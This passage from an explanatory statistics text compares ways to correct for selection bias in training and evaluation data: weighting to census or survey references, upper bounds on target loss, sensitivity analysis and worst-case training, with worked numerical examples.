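Weighting did much better in UK Biobank, where van Alten and colleagues used a census sample as the reference. It raised the share of participants reporting poor health to 8.5% and lowered the share of home owners to 75%, both close to the census figures. On average, it removed 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no variables.

That figure may overstate how well the method works, because the method was tested on the same variables used to build the weights. In a stricter test, the researchers checked each association using weights that left out both of its variables. These weights removed about 69% of the bias. This figure better indicates how well the weights correct variables that the census lacks, such as smoking. Weighting also reduced the effective sample size to an average of 32% of the original across the associations tested.

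*Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (Schoeler, Speed and colleagues, 2023) used a different reference, the Health Survey for England. The survey records smoking, drinking, income and body weight, but only 64 to 68% of the people approached took part, compared with 95% for the census. The paper's weights removed an average of 91% of the bias in correlations between the 14 variables it used.

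Each percentage measures how far the estimates moved towards that study's own reference set, so the 91% doesn't mean that these weights were better than the census weights. If healthier people are also more likely to answer the Health Survey, the weighted estimates inherit this bias and the percentage doesn't reflect it.

Schoeler and colleagues used the Health Survey's own weights, which partly correct for people who didn't respond, and compared the survey with census records. In both sources, 13% of people were 65 or older and 19% were retired, while the figures for UK Biobank were 19% and 34%. This agreement is good evidence for the variables that both sources record, but it can't show whether the survey has the right share of smokers, because the census doesn't record smoking. They acknowledge that bias can remain if the reference sample is not representative enough.

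The choice of reference may affect the conclusions. An earlier study by Stamatakis and colleagues weighted UK Biobank to 6,666 people from the Health Survey and found only small changes in the relation between lifestyle and death. Weighting to the census raised the estimated death rate of people who did no physical activity from 1.34 to 2.03 times that of very active people. The census study also had a far larger reference sample and more variables, so the Health Survey's lower response rate may not explain the difference.

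### A reference set that is a year old

A reference set can also be out of date. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* estimates how many Japanese job changers get a pay rise of more than 10%. The official figure appears 6 to 13 months late, while a private employment agency has its own data the next day. But the agency handles less than 5% of job changes, and its clients are not typical of job changers. In late 2018 their average age was about 31, compared with about 40 in the official survey, and 79% had degrees, compared with 35%.

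The reference set is official survey records from a year earlier, adjusted by a forecast of how many people find jobs through each channel. The researchers also doubt that the recorded attributes explain all the bias, so they multiply the weighted estimate by a constant β. β is the average ratio of the official figure to their own estimate over past periods.

With weights and β, the average error was 1.82 percentage points, and the best of twelve versions that also trained a predictive model reached 1.60. The benchmark, a simple extrapolation, had an error of 2.55. It can be written as

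agency's rate now × (official rate a year ago / agency's rate a year ago)

The ratio in brackets works like an unweighted β from a single period. The improvement from 2.55 to 1.82 therefore reflects both weighting and averaging β over several periods, and the results don't separate the two effects.

The use of β is worth copying where possible. It can correct for a stable fault in the reference set, but only because the remaining error can be measured once the official figures are available. Someone training a face generator has no such figures.

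### An upper bound from partial information

Liu and colleagues consider a user who has no adequate reference set. The user knows some of the variables that influenced selection and has target records for them, perhaps from a census, but has only means and variances for the other variables. This information isn't enough to calculate the model's loss on the target population, but it may be enough to calculate an upper bound on that loss.

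Let k stand for the selection variables with target records, such as income and education, and r for the remaining selection variables, such as disability. The bound is

loss on the target ≤ E_bias[w(k) × φ × loss]

w(k) = p_target(k) / p_bias(k)

φ = [largest value of p_bias(x, y | k, r) over all r] / p_bias(x, y | k)

The first weight, w(k), is the usual density ratio. The factor φ allows for the worst case in the remaining variables. Among people with the same k, the target density of (x, y) is an average of p_bias(x, y | k, r) over the values of r. The user doesn't know the proportions in this average, but it can't exceed its largest component.

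The proof needs three assumptions:

- Among people with the same k and r, selection doesn't depend on the inputs or the outcome.
- Everything that can occur in the target can also occur in the biased data.
- The loss is never negative.

Suppose everyone has the same income and education, so w(k) can be left out. The model has a loss of 0.9 on hard cases and 0.1 on easy ones. In the biased data, 10% of people have a disability. Half of them are hard cases, as are 10% of the people without a disability. Hard cases therefore make up 14% of the biased data, and the average loss is 0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.1 ≈ 0.21. The bound replaces 14% with the highest rate of hard cases in either group, 50%, and 86% with the highest rate of easy cases, 90%. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.54.

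The true loss would be 0.28 if 30% of the target population had a disability, and 0.50 if everyone did. The bound is higher than even 0.50 because it is calculated using the worst group for hard cases and the worst group for easy cases separately, so the shares used add up to 140%.

To apply the bound, the user must also find out which variables belong in r. Liu and colleagues look for weights that make the means or variances of the biased data match the target's, and keep the variables that these weights reliably depend on.

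The method was tested on 255,612 participants in All of Us, the American volunteer cohort, by treating them as the target and simulating a biased selection. The table covers 30 prediction tasks. An estimate counts as safe if it falls below the true loss by no more than a small tolerance.

| Method | Safe estimates | Average difference from the true loss |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 97% | +0.06 |
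| Weighting on the known selection variables | 82% | −0.01 |
| Raking | 79% | −0.01 |
| Entropy balancing | 74% | −0.01 |

The comparison of safe estimates favours the bound because the other methods try to estimate the loss itself, so they should sometimes fall below it. Those methods were closer to the true loss on average. The bound suits users for whom overestimating a model's performance is much worse than underestimating it. It was fairly tight, exceeding the true loss by more than 0.17 in only 5% of cases.

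Liu and colleagues tested the bound on real selection bias, using emergency patients at one American hospital, from the MIMIC-IV database, as the biased data and All of Us as the target. For models predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound was close to the loss in All of Us and did substantially better than the alternatives. For deaths in hospital, it predicted that performance would worsen, but All of Us lacks the outcomes needed to check this. Liu and colleagues call All of Us nationally representative, but its participants are volunteers. The test therefore shows how well the bound predicts performance in that cohort, which may differ from performance in the US population.

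The bound can be too low if the sample is small or the selection is strong. It also requires that the biased data record every variable in r. If an unrecorded variable affected both selection and the outcome, the first assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Asking how wrong the reference set would have to be

Sensitivity analysis shows how much the results could change if the reference set is unrepresentative by up to an assumed amount. The user assumes that the missing factor, p_target(x) / p_ref(x), lies between 1/Γ and Γ for every example, then calculates the range of results this allows, without having to measure the factor itself. Γ = 1 means that the reference distribution matches the target exactly.

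The earlier model has a loss of 0.2 on women and 0.6 on men, and suppose the reference set has equal numbers of each. If only the group shares can be wrong, Γ = 1.5 allows any share of men between 33% and 67%, so the average loss lies between 0.33 and 0.47. The rival model has a loss of 0.3 on both groups, so it is better throughout this range. The ranking would change only if men made up less than 25% of the target, which requires a Γ above 2. A user who finds an error that large implausible can choose the rival without knowing the exact share of men.

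The data can't reveal Γ, but past errors give some idea of its size. The Facebook survey found 30% of adults unvaccinated when the true figure was 47%, so correcting that share required a factor of 47/30 ≈ 1.57. Correcting the Household Pulse figure required a factor of about 1.4.

Sensitivity analysis doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but it makes the conclusions less definite. Liu and colleagues object that users often choose the limit arbitrarily and can end up with very wide ranges. The range is widest when users assume nothing about the people who are missing. In UK Biobank, only 5.5% of those invited took part, so without any assumptions about the rest, the share in poor health among everyone invited could be anything from 0.2% to 94.7%.

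Worst-case training changes the model as well. It looks for the model whose loss is lowest under the least favourable target that the user considers plausible. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (2022) does this by replacing each example's loss L with

L/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) × a + (Γ − 1/Γ) × max(L − a, 0)

Training chooses the threshold a together with the model. In the simpler version, which uses one threshold for all examples, the examples with the highest losses get a weight of Γ and the rest get 1/Γ. Because the weights must average 1, the high-loss group is 1/(Γ + 1) of the examples. With Γ = 2, the third with the highest losses count double and the others count half. In the paper's main version, the threshold can vary with the input, which protects against selection that depends on the outcome among people with the same inputs.

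The accuracy lost to worst-case training depends on how far the model has to compromise between groups. Suppose a model must give everyone the same prediction, the right answer is 0 for women and 1 for men, and the loss is squared error. The reference set has 30% men, but the user thinks the target could have anywhere from 10% to 50%. A model trained in the ordinary way on the reference set predicts 0.3, while one trained for the worst case predicts 0.5, the best prediction for a target with 50% men.

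| Men in the target | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Worst-case training does 0.04 better if the target has 50% men, 0.04 worse if the reference set was right, and 0.12 worse if men are rarer than in the reference set. A model that could distinguish women from men would predict both correctly, so the choice of method wouldn't matter. Training against a wider range of plausible targets gives more protection but usually does worse when the reference set is right.

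Real data give little reason to expect a large benefit from worst-case training. In the 172 pairs of tabular distributions described earlier, worst-case methods did no better than ordinary training. One likely reason is that the worst case a method trains for may differ greatly from the actual shift. Worst-case training is easier to justify when the user can name the reference sample's likely fault, such as too few men, and limit the plausible targets to those that differ from the sample in that way.
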